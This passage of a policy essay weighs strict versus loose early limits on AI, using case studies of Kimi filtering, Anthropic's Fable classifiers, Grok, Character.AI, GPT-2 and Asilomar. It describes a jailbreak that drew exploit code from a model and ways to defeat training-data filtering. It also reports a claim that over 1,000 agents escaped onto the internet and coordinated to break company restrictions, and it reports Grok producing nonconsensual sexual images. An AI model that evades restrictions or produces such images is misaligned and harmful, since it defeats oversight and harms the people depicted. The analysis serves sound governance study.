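Outsiders have since tested K3.1 Pro too. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) notes that AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and ran K3.1 Pro as released.

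| Simulated network | K3.1 Pro | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company, attacker already inside | Finished 3 of 10 attempts | Finished 2 of 10 |
| Harder version, attacker starts outside | Finished 1 of 10 | Finished none; reached step 21 of 23 at best |
| Well-secured network with no planted route in | Finished none of 12 | Finished none of 12 |

With so few attempts, AISI could not rule out modest differences between the models. The networks also had no active defenders. But K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, and *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) puts the cost of each successful attack at about $42.

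AISI did not test exploit development, so its results neither confirm nor contradict Moonshot's figures. It also had no unfiltered version of the model for comparison. But its tests showed that the filtered model was still skilled enough to match one that Anthropic had made available only to vetted users.

Filtering also did not noticeably delay the spread of this skill. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, roughly when that estimate would have predicted without any filtering. An unfiltered version might have done better still.

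The test is consistent with Moonshot's stated aim. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already broken into the well-secured network that K3.1 Pro failed to breach, so the release did not extend the overall frontier. A company can meet that aim and still give the public a capable hacking tool.

### Facts can be missing, skills overlap

Filtering works best on facts that a model can't easily deduce. For example, the changes that make a virus spread more easily depend on the details of that virus, and scientists learned many of those details only through experiments. A model that has never read the results may be unable to deduce them, however well it reasons.

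Finding software flaws depends much more on skills that programmers use every day. For example, a program might set aside space for a 64-character name but never check the name's length, so a longer name would overwrite whatever is stored next to that space. A programmer fixing the bug and an attacker exploiting it both have to notice the missing check. Using the bug to take control of the program also requires specialized techniques, but much of that work is reading code closely, predicting what the computer will do and finding out why an attempt failed. A developer that removed all practice of this kind from a model's training would end up with a model that programs poorly.

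Software also gives quick feedback. An agent that doesn't know a technique can run the program, see how it crashes and try something else, perhaps hundreds of times in an afternoon. In biology, a model that lacks a fact may need someone to spend weeks on a laboratory experiment to find it. General skill can therefore make up for missing knowledge much more easily in hacking than in work on pathogens, at least while laboratory experiments need people to run them.

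Tests of Kimi K3 support the view that hacking depends more on skill than on factual knowledge. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that the strongest closed models still clearly outperformed K3 on the hardest tasks. It attributed the gap less to basic security knowledge than to reliability over long operations and the ability to adapt after setbacks. Developers train models in those qualities for ordinary programming, and Moonshot did so heavily for K3.1 Pro. If much of the danger comes from those qualities, removing documents about hacking would leave most of that danger in place.

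The contrast is one of degree, because laboratory work also takes skills that a filter may not remove, and some hacking knowledge is factual, such as the details of how a particular product protects its memory. A filter can remove those facts, which may account for the effect Moonshot's filter did have. In 2025, O'Brien was interested in whether developers could remove offensive hacking knowledge without harming other software engineering abilities. He expected this to be difficult, but he had expected the same of biology, where *Deep Ignorance* then produced good results. Moonshot's experiment was not a thorough test, which would filter hacking material from the start of pretraining and check both hacking and other software engineering abilities.

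### O'Brien's second thoughts

O'Brien became more pessimistic about filtering after Moonshot's announcement. He still thinks filtering keeps a model from learning a subject, but he now stresses that it is not enough for open-weight models. *Deep Ignorance* had reported that fine-tuning a model or supplying it with relevant material could defeat filtering, but O'Brien now thinks the study should have emphasized how an attacker would get around filtering rather than what filtering could achieve.

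O'Brien had also changed his mind about how much help a modified model could give. The 2025 study argued in a footnote that if a model needs a search tool for knowledge it lacks, it probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same tool directly. That argument is reasonable for a chatbot that finds and summarizes documents, but much weaker for an agent that also writes software, runs it and corrects its mistakes. O'Brien now uses Claude agents around the clock to automate his experiments, and says they help him enormously even though he can already program.

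His own experience is only an anecdote, but it shows the flaw in the footnote. Someone can have all the information a task requires and still lack the time or patience to do it. This applies most directly to hacking, where an agent can do nearly all the work on a computer, and less directly to biology, where people still have to do the laboratory work.

O'Brien also worries that companies will treat filtering as a robust solution. He thought one could plausibly accuse Moonshot of "safetywashing", or making a product sound safer than it is, because its measured results were weak and news headlines left that out. The accusation seems somewhat harsh, since Moonshot published the comparison showing how much ability remained. But someone who read only that the company had curbed the model's hacking ability could easily have imagined a much larger reduction than 9.5 points.

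O'Brien wants developers of open-weight models to invest immediately in methods that resist tampering. He thinks a robust method would prevent a model from learning the restricted subject later or reasoning about it when a user supplies the material. He thinks this requires new science, because more aggressive use of today's filters would stop working as models improve. Even a method that succeeded for pathogens might not suit hacking, because a model that could not reason about a security flaw in a piece of code could not help a programmer fix it.

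## Strict at launch or strict later

The second sense of "early" is early in a product's life. Because a company can change the limits on a hosted model at any time, it can launch with strict limits and relax them later, or launch with few and add more if problems appear. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with strict limits, but its first change afterward made them stricter.

### Launch, suspension and return

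Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026, with classifiers covering hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user. The limit on AI development work was an exception and was hidden at first. In its launch post, Anthropic said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, though across all subjects the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

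Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why the company made the safety margin so wide. It ranks hacking requests by how dangerous they look. Some are clearly harmful, such as a request to build a chain of exploits. Others are ambiguous, such as a request to look for security holes, which both attackers and defenders do. The safety margin covers the least dangerous-looking requests, which are probably harmless. Someone with a weak jailbreak gets only as far as the margin, so they gain little. The margin therefore protects against deliberate attacks as well as the classifier's own mistakes.

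Amazon researchers found a jailbreak of this kind that got Fable 5 to identify security holes and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report, and on June 12 it imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

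Anthropic objected the same day. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* argued that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same security holes, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak added almost no risk. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could repeat the test. The government's case is harder to assess because its letter, according to Anthropic, gave no details of the security concern.

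Anthropic tightened the safeguards anyway. It worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not variations on it. If Anthropic was right about the other models, the new classifier probably did more to settle the dispute than to prevent attacks.

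The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Tom's Hardware notes that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had held some of the top benchmark positions by default while Fable 5 was offline. Many users thought the returned model had become less intelligent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) recounts that outside testers took a day to trace this to a classifier that was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The model's weights had not changed. Anthropic's notices had evidently not made this clear to everyone.

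### How Anthropic redrew the biology boundary

A developer can train a classifier to tell harmful and harmless requests apart more accurately, instead of just making it less sensitive. Anthropic mostly describes this approach in its account of its August 7 change to Fable 5's biology safeguards.

The company first added detailed descriptions of harmless uses to the classifier's "constitution", the written rules about what to block and allow. It asked internal and external experts to comment, built new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful requests and on dual-use research.

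A classifier that covers nearly all of biology will block a question about what a high white blood cell count means, but one with a rule that separates reading a test result from growing a pathogen can let it through. After the change, Fable 5 answered many more questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, and could help doctors with more clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, which by then was Opus 5.

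If the old and new classifiers faced similar requests, the 85% drop in biology fallbacks means that Anthropic later decided Fable 5 could answer about 85 of every 100 biology requests it had been turning away. But the company gave no matching figure for the harmful requests that each version missed, so outsiders can't tell how much protection, if any, it gave up.

It is also unclear how much of this improvement depended on launching first. Anthropic could have predicted that people would ask about their blood tests. The strict launch let programmers use Fable 5 while Anthropic finished work it might otherwise have done before release.

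### What versions 5.1 and 5.2 changed

Fable 5.1, released on September 1, let everyone search for flaws in source code but still blocked searches for flaws in compiled binaries. Programmers write source code, which is compiled into the machine-readable binaries that companies usually distribute. Defenders normally have the source code of their own programs, while attackers often have only the binary, so a classifier can use the type of file a user supplies as a clue to their intent. This clue is weaker for open-source software, because attackers can read that source code too.

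The system card for 5.1 shows that Anthropic loosened this limit even though the underlying model, Mythos 5.1, had become better at hacking. It wrote working exploits in 98% of attempts on the Firefox test, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive programming than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5 did. Fable 5.1's biology safeguards stayed the same.

Customer complaints seem to have influenced the change. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the release partly as a response to feedback on price, data retention and safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that this could become the standard way to launch models. If so, a company that starts strict has a commercial reason to loosen its safeguards, at least where the blocked users are paying customers.

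The safeguards still lowered performance on tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. paddo points out a footnote in which Anthropic attributes a 5.1-point loss on Terminal-Bench to the safeguards.

Version 5.2, released on November 9, mainly widened access for vetted users. In its launch post, Anthropic said it had recently expanded its verification programs for cybersecurity and the life sciences. For everyone else, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many queries on these subjects still go to older models. The restrictions reduced performance only slightly in some technical fields. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and the less restricted Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

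People whose work the classifiers do flag can be at a greater disadvantage with each release. Flagged hacking requests in Claude's apps generally go to Opus 4.8, as they did in June, while Fable has improved twice. The gap between the model a security engineer without an exemption can use for this work and the best one available therefore widens, even if the classifiers keep flagging the same kinds of requests.

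It is also hard to predict when Anthropic will move the boundary again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the new model had not reached CB-2, the company's second biology threshold, but complained that it had not made clear what test result would have met that threshold. A company that starts strict and promises to loosen could reduce this uncertainty by publishing what evidence would lead it to do so.

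### Eight weeks under three policies

A simple calculation compares a strict launch with the alternatives. Suppose a company needs eight weeks to build a precise classifier for one risky subject. It can hold the model back until the classifier is ready, launch with the whole subject blocked, or launch with no block. Full use of the model is worth 100 units a week to its users, and the risky subject accounts for 5 of those units.

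Delay loses all the use for eight weeks, or 800 units. A strict launch loses only the use in the blocked subject, or 40 units. An open launch loses no use but exposes the public to misuse for eight weeks. Let h be the harm expected each week when the subject is open, in the same units, and suppose that a strict filter fails to prevent 5% of it:

delay = 800

strict launch = 40 + 0.4h

open launch = 8h

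| Expected weekly harm if the subject is open | Delay | Strict launch | Open launch | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 800 | 40.4 | 8 | Open launch |
| 50 units | 800 | 60 | 400 | Strict launch |
| 5,000 units | 800 | 2,040 | 40,000 | Delay |

An open launch loses the least when the expected harm is below about 5.3 units a week, delay loses the least when it is above 1,900, and a strict launch loses the least in between. That range is wide because the filter prevents most of the harm while giving up only a twentieth of the use. If the risky subject made up half of the model's value, a strict launch would lose 400 units before any harm, and an open launch would be better up to about 53 units of expected harm a week.

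The filter's reliability matters most when the danger is extreme. If the filter missed 20% of the harm instead of 5%, delay would become the better choice at 475 units a week. A company that calls its model potentially catastrophic therefore needs strong evidence that its filter works before it can use this argument to justify launching.

The estimated loss of 40 units is probably too high for Fable 5, because Opus 4.8 still answered the blocked requests. If a fallback answer is worth four fifths as much as a full one, the loss drops to 8 units. But some users lose more than others, and a small biology company that loses its main use of the model may have to buy another product.

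The calculation also assumes that the restriction ends on time. Five months after launch, Fable was still sending professional virology questions to another model. But a strict launch that loses 5 units of use a week would take 160 weeks, about three years, to lose as much use as an eight-week delay. The risk of slow loosening is therefore a weak reason to delay, though it is a stronger reason to choose an open launch.

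The example also leaves out that outsiders may intervene. From June 9 to August 7, Fable 5 was available for about 40 days and suspended for about 19. In the example's units, the suspension caused a loss of about 270 and the strict safeguards a loss of about 29. A minor bypass that probably helped no attacker therefore led to more than nine times the loss from all the deliberate blocking. Strict safeguards did not prevent the suspension, though an open launch might have provoked a longer one.

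A near-certain small harm can also have the same expected value as a tiny chance of a disaster. A company can refund customers for eight weeks of bad service, but it can't compensate the victims of a pandemic. When the worst outcome can't be compensated, it is reasonable to choose a strict launch at a lower level of expected harm than the table suggests.

### Grok and photographs of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a clear example of restrictions added after harm had occurred. Around the start of 2026, people on Musk's social network X used it to alter photographs so that women, and some children, appeared nearly naked. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on January 2 that Grok had created and published images of minors in minimal clothing, even though its acceptable use policy prohibited sexualizing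 children.

On January 9, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. This was a poor restriction because it depended on whether the user paid, which has little to do with whether the person in a photograph has consented. Non-subscribers on X could no longer make even harmless pictures, while subscribers could continue using the tool. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that the separate Grok app still made images without a subscription. Nolan's *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (2026) reported that critics called the measure "insulting" and "not effective".

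According to ForkLog, Indonesia suspended access to Grok on January 10, and Malaysia ordered temporary restrictions the next day. California's attorney general opened an investigation. Musk replied that Grok makes images only when users ask for them and refuses to produce anything illegal, although "hostile hacks" could lead to unexpected results. But users also have to request weapons advice, and developers restrict it because some people will ask.

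On January 14 the company announced a block on using the Grok account on X to edit images of real people into revealing clothing. Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the block applied to every user on X, including subscribers. SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized images of real people* (2026) describes a narrower promise to stop generating images of real people in a state of undress where such images are illegal. TechSpot reported that the company also kept its earlier restriction, so users who had done nothing wrong still had to pay to make any picture through the Grok account.

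The new block worked only in part. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later in January with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualized images in most cases, even after they told it that the person shown did not consent. The test was small, but it suggests that the company added the filter in a hurry and did not make it robust.

Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported that, at the peak, people used Grok thousands of times an hour to undress others in public replies without their consent. Even at 2,000 an hour, one day would produce 48,000 images. A filter added later couldn't undo this. The company could delete the images from X, but it couldn't delete the copies people had saved or make viewers forget them.

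xAI also had little to learn from waiting. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues had described this kind of abuse two years earlier, and a strict launch would have cost honest users little.

OpenAI took the opposite course with DALL-E 2, an image generator it introduced in April 2022. At first it prohibited users from uploading photographs with realistic faces, which also blocked many innocent uses, such as trying out a hairstyle or changing the background of a family picture. It allowed these uploads in September 2022, saying it had improved its filters and its detection of misuse. The company loosened this content limit once it thought it had a more precise one.

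The two cases are not a controlled comparison, because DALL-E 2 produced less realistic pictures than Grok and had no social network attached to spread them. But they do show that the strict start didn't have to be permanent. OpenAI blocked face editing for about five months, and users then got most of the benefit that the broad ban had denied them.

### Limits that come after a habit

Character.AI had difficulty removing a feature because users had grown attached to it. The service lets people hold long conversations with invented characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. Other families later sued too.

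On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 by November 25. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the limit over the following weeks. It also introduced age checks and offered teenagers other features, such as tools for making videos and stories. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle the Garcia case and several others.

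The company said that people under 18 made up less than 10% of its users. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, expected to lose some of them. The restriction also burdened adults, because a service that treats children differently has to estimate everyone's age and may ask for identification when it mistakes an adult for a minor. The gradual reduction suggests that the company expected an abrupt end to be hard on teenagers who talked to its chatbots every day.

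It is hard to say what this achieved. The change removed one kind of conversation for the minors whom Character.AI identified, but some could pass as adults or move to a competing app. If that app had weaker protections, the restriction might leave them worse off. The change also came too late for the families who had already sued, although the lawsuits did not establish how much the chatbots had contributed to each death.

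An earlier case shows how strongly users may resist losing something they already have. In February 2023, Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, stopped its chatbots from taking part in erotic role-play. Many users regarded their chatbot as a romantic partner, and some said the change felt like losing a person. Moderators of a Replika forum posted links to suicide prevention services. In March, Luka restored the old version for people who had joined before February 1 but kept the restriction for newer users.

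Luka, in effect, decided that the same limit was acceptable for people who had never had the feature but not for those who had relied on it. This is good evidence that expectations affect how hard a restriction is on users, although it comes from an app to which people become emotionally attached. People who use a chatbot to debug software may be annoyed when it becomes stricter, but they are less likely to grieve.

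The eight-week calculation is biased toward the open launch because it omits the loss from removing an established feature. If removal adds 20 units of loss in distress and departing customers, a strict launch becomes the better choice at about 2.6 units of weekly harm instead of 5.3. With a companion app the added loss could be much larger, and it probably grows the longer the feature stays available.

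A strict launch also creates expectations if the company calls the restrictions temporary. Fable 5's users had read that the safeguards were temporary and that Anthropic would reduce false positives quickly, so they had reason to complain when the July classifier produced more of them. Still, customers waiting for a feature have not yet built a business or a relationship around it.

### What real use can teach

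The best reason to launch with few limits is that users do things nobody thought to test. But a strict launch still provides some of this evidence, because the company receives the requests it blocks. Anthropic required 30-day retention of data from all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, partly to find new attacks and reduce false positives. In principle, it can run a revised classifier on old requests to see which ones the classifier would now allow. Retaining this data reduces users' privacy, and Anthropic acknowledged that the policy hurt it with customers.

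A strict launch prevents developers from learning what people would have done with the blocked answers. If Fable 5 blocks virology questions for five months and no attack follows, the filter may have stopped one, or nobody may have been planning one. An open launch could help separate these explanations, but in virology it might also lead to an epidemic.

Strict limits can also change which requests users make. A biologist whom Fable 5 turned away ten times in June may have stopped asking by August. Fallbacks would then become less frequent even if the classifier had not improved. Anthropic says it measured the 85% reduction in its own testing, which can avoid this problem if both classifiers are tested on the same requests. But that testing can't show how many biologists had already given up on the model.

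For less severe risks, a company can answer requests and monitor them for misuse. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts hacking prompts into those it allows, monitors or blocks. Monitoring suits cases where one answer does little damage and misuse is easier to detect from a pattern of requests than from any single one. It is a poor substitute for blocking when a single output is itself harmful, as with a fake nude.

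How quickly harm becomes visible matters too. Outsiders could count the Grok images within days of the first reports, but emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, and a parent may not notice it until something has gone badly wrong. When harm is this slow to appear, an open launch produces its most useful evidence after many users have formed the habit that makes tightening painful. For a companion service, a modest daily limit from launch could have slowed the attachment while researchers studied it, and the company could have raised the limit later if the results were reassuring.

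## Whether early rules are easier to set than later ones

Anthropic could change Fable 5's limits within weeks because it ran the service itself. A rule for a whole technology binds many developers, and by the time the rule's faults show, people may have built products and careers around it. People who work on technology policy have long asked whether such a rule is easier to set while the technology is young.

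### Collingridge's dilemma

To avoid a technology's bad effects, a society has to know what they are and still be able to change the technology. Collingridge (1980) argued in *The social control of technology* that these conditions seldom hold at the same time. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his best-known sentence, which begins "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". He continued that by the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

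Change gets harder because people adjust to the technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct control. Leaded petrol is an example. Oil companies began selling it in 1923, carmakers designed engines that needed it, and the United States did not finish removing lead from road fuel until 1996. But doctors had warned about lead poisoning by 1925. They could foresee the harm but could not prove it at the doses the public would breathe, so apparent ignorance about a new technology's harms may be an unresolved dispute over the evidence.

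Collingridge doubted that better prediction would resolve the dilemma and recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct later. For AI, that favors limits on hosted models, which a company can change quickly, and counts against publishing weights, which nobody can recall.

Recent writers draw different lessons about AI. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) raises the "pacing problem", law's tendency to move more slowly than technology, and observes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues for acting early because harm in a complex system can cascade before regulators have seen all of it. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), however, cites early attempts to regulate cyber activities as examples of over-extension.

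*The Goldilocks zone of governing technology* (2025) criticizes the European Union's AI Act for categories that assume regulators can define risk in advance. The Act's history supports this criticism. The European Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems mainly by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for such models.

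### Four claims in one

The view that rules are easier to set early combines four claims: that a restriction takes less work to build then, that fewer users and businesses depend on the unrestricted version, that fewer competitors have to agree, and that rule-makers already know enough to target the rule well.

The claim that restrictions are easier to build early is truer of a single model than of the technology as a whole. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used so little computation that a developer that decided to filter only after training, and had to train again, would need roughly 120 times as much. But developers get another chance to filter with little computation each time they train a new model. Safeguards also improve with the technology, since today's classifiers are language models of a kind nobody had in 2019. Waiting may therefore make a restriction easier to build for hosted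 models, though it can make one impossible for open-weight models.

The claim about dependence is better supported. Replika's users grieved when they lost a feature they had used for months, but people have no such attachment to a product that does not exist yet. This makes an early rule easier to pass, though not necessarily less harmful. If a rule stops a drug from being developed, for example, the patients it would have helped do not lobby against the rule because they do not know who they are.

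Agreement also gets harder as an industry grows. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of accepting a limit, the chance that all of them accept it is about 73% with three developers and about 21% with 15. A law can remove the need for unanimous consent, but in a larger industry more companies will lobby against it.

Rules are less disruptive and easier to agree on when a technology has few users, because few people depend on it. But with few users there is also little evidence about the technology's effects, so early rules are likely to address the wrong problems.

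Early rules may be easier to set, but how much that matters depends on how badly they miss the real danger. Suppose a rule takes 1 unit of effort to adopt early and 10 units late, and a late rule has an 80% chance of addressing the real danger. Late action then takes an average of 12.5 units of effort for each rule that addresses the danger. Early action takes less only if an early rule has more than an 8% chance of addressing it. This low threshold helps explain why early action appeals to people. But the calculation omits the harm that occurs during the wait, which favors acting early, and the damage a misdirected rule does while it lasts, which favors waiting.

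### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It published only a version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full model, mainly because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abusive posts. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

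GPT-2 was very easy to restrict because withholding the full model cost OpenAI almost nothing, no business relied on it, and the company needed nobody's consent. But the restriction did not keep the ability scarce, because many people could copy a language model even though few companies were competing to build one. In August 2019, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

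The restriction now looks premature. GPT-2 often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and researchers today use models of about its size for small-scale experiments, as Sam and colleagues did with their 1.7-billion-parameter models. The restriction also looks partly misdirected. The developers' most serious current worries, help with pathogens and attacks on computer networks, played no real part in the decision, because no language model could then do much of either. Propagandists did start using language models a few years later, but those models were far stronger than GPT-2.

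Defenders of the staged release value it mostly as a rehearsal. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The delay gave outside researchers time to study each version before the next came out. A team at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of generated news stories, and the full model averaged 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version half its size. This suggested that releasing the full model would add little risk. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized the full model's output about 95% of the time.

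These findings were well worth a nine-month wait for the largest GPT-2. The loss of credibility may have been more serious. Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and people who remember a warning about a harmless model have some reason to discount the next warning. The episode is good evidence for releasing models in stages when nobody knows what they will do, but weak evidence that a developer can tell early which abilities will need restricting.

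### The recombinant DNA guidelines

Molecular biologists imposed strict early limits on themselves in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus could escape and spread cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions matched to its estimated risk.

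The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in June 1976. They set four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and banned some experiments. In 1978, a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to fly to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because it needed a sufficiently secure facility. Its rival Genentech succeeded first by building the gene from chemicals, a method the guidelines did not restrict in the same way. The guidelines treated two ways of making the same product differently, for reasons that had little to do with how dangerous the product was.

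Most of the evidence that followed was reassuring. The standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. Biologists discovered in 1977 that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so bacteria would usually fail to make the animal protein. To test the feared route directly, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found it far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. NIH loosened the guidelines substantially in 1978 and several times after that, until most experiments needed only ordinary precautions or were exempt.

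This is the best historical support for starting strict, but it depended on the rules being guidelines that NIH could revise itself as results came in. Congress considered several bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none, which was lucky, because a statute would probably have been harder to loosen.

The comparison between Asilomar and AI is weakest on evidence. Researchers were working with much the same bacterium in 1982 as in 1975, so earlier reassuring results still applied. AI developers replace their models every few months, and a test showing that one model is harmless provides little evidence about its successor. Asilomar also dealt with accidents, and its organizers set biological weapons aside, whereas most capability restrictions on AI exist because of people who intend harm. A laboratory can test whether a bacterium survives in the gut, but no experiment can establish what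 a future attacker will attempt.

NIH could also enforce the rules it wrote by withdrawing funding from anyone who broke them. Most of the scientists depended on that money, and they were not yet selling anything. No government agency has that power over the leading AI companies. A microbiologist can also do useful work with an organism that never leaves the building, while an AI company earns its money by letting the public use its model.

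### Promises with a condition attached

A conditional commitment is a promise to apply a stated safeguard once a model shows a stated ability. It is a sensible answer to the dilemma because developers can agree to it early, while few customers depend on the dangerous ability, and the safeguard burdens nobody until there is evidence that the ability exists. The thresholds in companies' safety policies work this way.

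Under this arrangement, someone must still guess early which abilities will matter and describe them precisely enough to test. The full burden of the safeguard also comes late, when the company has the most to lose by accepting it. The company may then abandon its commitment, as Anthropic did when it withdrew its promise to halt development.

Anthropic applied its best-known conditional commitment on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Its policy required them for any model that reached a threshold much like the later CB-1, but that also covered radiological and nuclear weapons. The protections included classifiers that blocked a narrow range of weapons-related answers and stronger security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. It had ruled this out for every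 earlier model but could not for Opus 4, so it acted as if the threshold had been met.

The model's system card shows why the company was unsure. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, about 2.5 times the 25% scored by those with only the internet. That is a large gain, but the trial scored only written plans.

The later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear advantage for novices using models from about the same time, so the ASL-3 decision may have been a false alarm. It was still reasonable at the time, because the safeguard was narrow and Anthropic could have removed it if better evidence had shown that the model was below the threshold.

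### When the tests cannot settle it

Inconclusive results are likely to be common, because the cheapest tests can rule out a danger but can't establish that it is real. A model that fails a virology exam is unlikely to guide a beginner through making a virus, but a model that passes may not be able to either. Once models pass all the exams, only slow and expensive trials with people are left. By the time Hong and colleagues published their trial, developers had released newer models.

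Someone then has to decide what to do in the meantime. Suppose p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, L is the expected harm if it has and the developer does nothing, and s is the cost of a safeguard that would prevent the harm. The safeguard is worthwhile if

p × L > s

If L is 100 units and a narrow classifier costs 1, the developer should use the classifier when p is above 1%. If halting the model's release costs 50, p has to be above 50% to justify it. The same ambiguous test result can therefore justify a classifier but not a halt. This difference is hard to see in a policy that ties several safeguards to one threshold.

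Anthropic's record roughly fits the formula. With Mythos 5, it again took precautions when it was unsure about the lower threshold, CB-1, but it did not take those for the higher one, CB-2, despite having doubts there too. Anthropic may have weighed the tradeoffs soundly, or companies may find it easier to be cautious when they give up little by it. Outsiders have no good way to tell which.

Repeated precaution also makes a conditional promise unconditional in practice. If no affordable test can show that a capable model is below the threshold, every later model will get the safeguard, even if it doesn't need it. This hardly matters when the safeguard is a narrow classifier, but it would matter a great deal for a commitment to stop development. Developers could make such promises more informative by stating in advance who has to prove what when results are ambiguous, and what evidence would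 let them lift a safeguard.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence. It would set legal limits before the most feared systems exist. The ban would cover any system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, 2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill has not passed, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in the Republican-controlled Congress of the time (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

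The bill would also pause work on "advanced" AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. The bill would outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic".

The sponsors mainly argue that developers are already losing control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. By its account, OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. The announcement also lists conditional promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause if their safeguards fell behind, and says that none of them took meaningful steps to keep those promises. Casar told reporters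 that no other industry operates on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI.

For superintelligence itself, the case for acting early is fairly strong. No business depends on such a system, and few companies could try to build one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes postponing it by treaty, asks how governments should respond even if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10%. If governments wait for proof of a risk like that, the proof could come too late for anyone to act on it.

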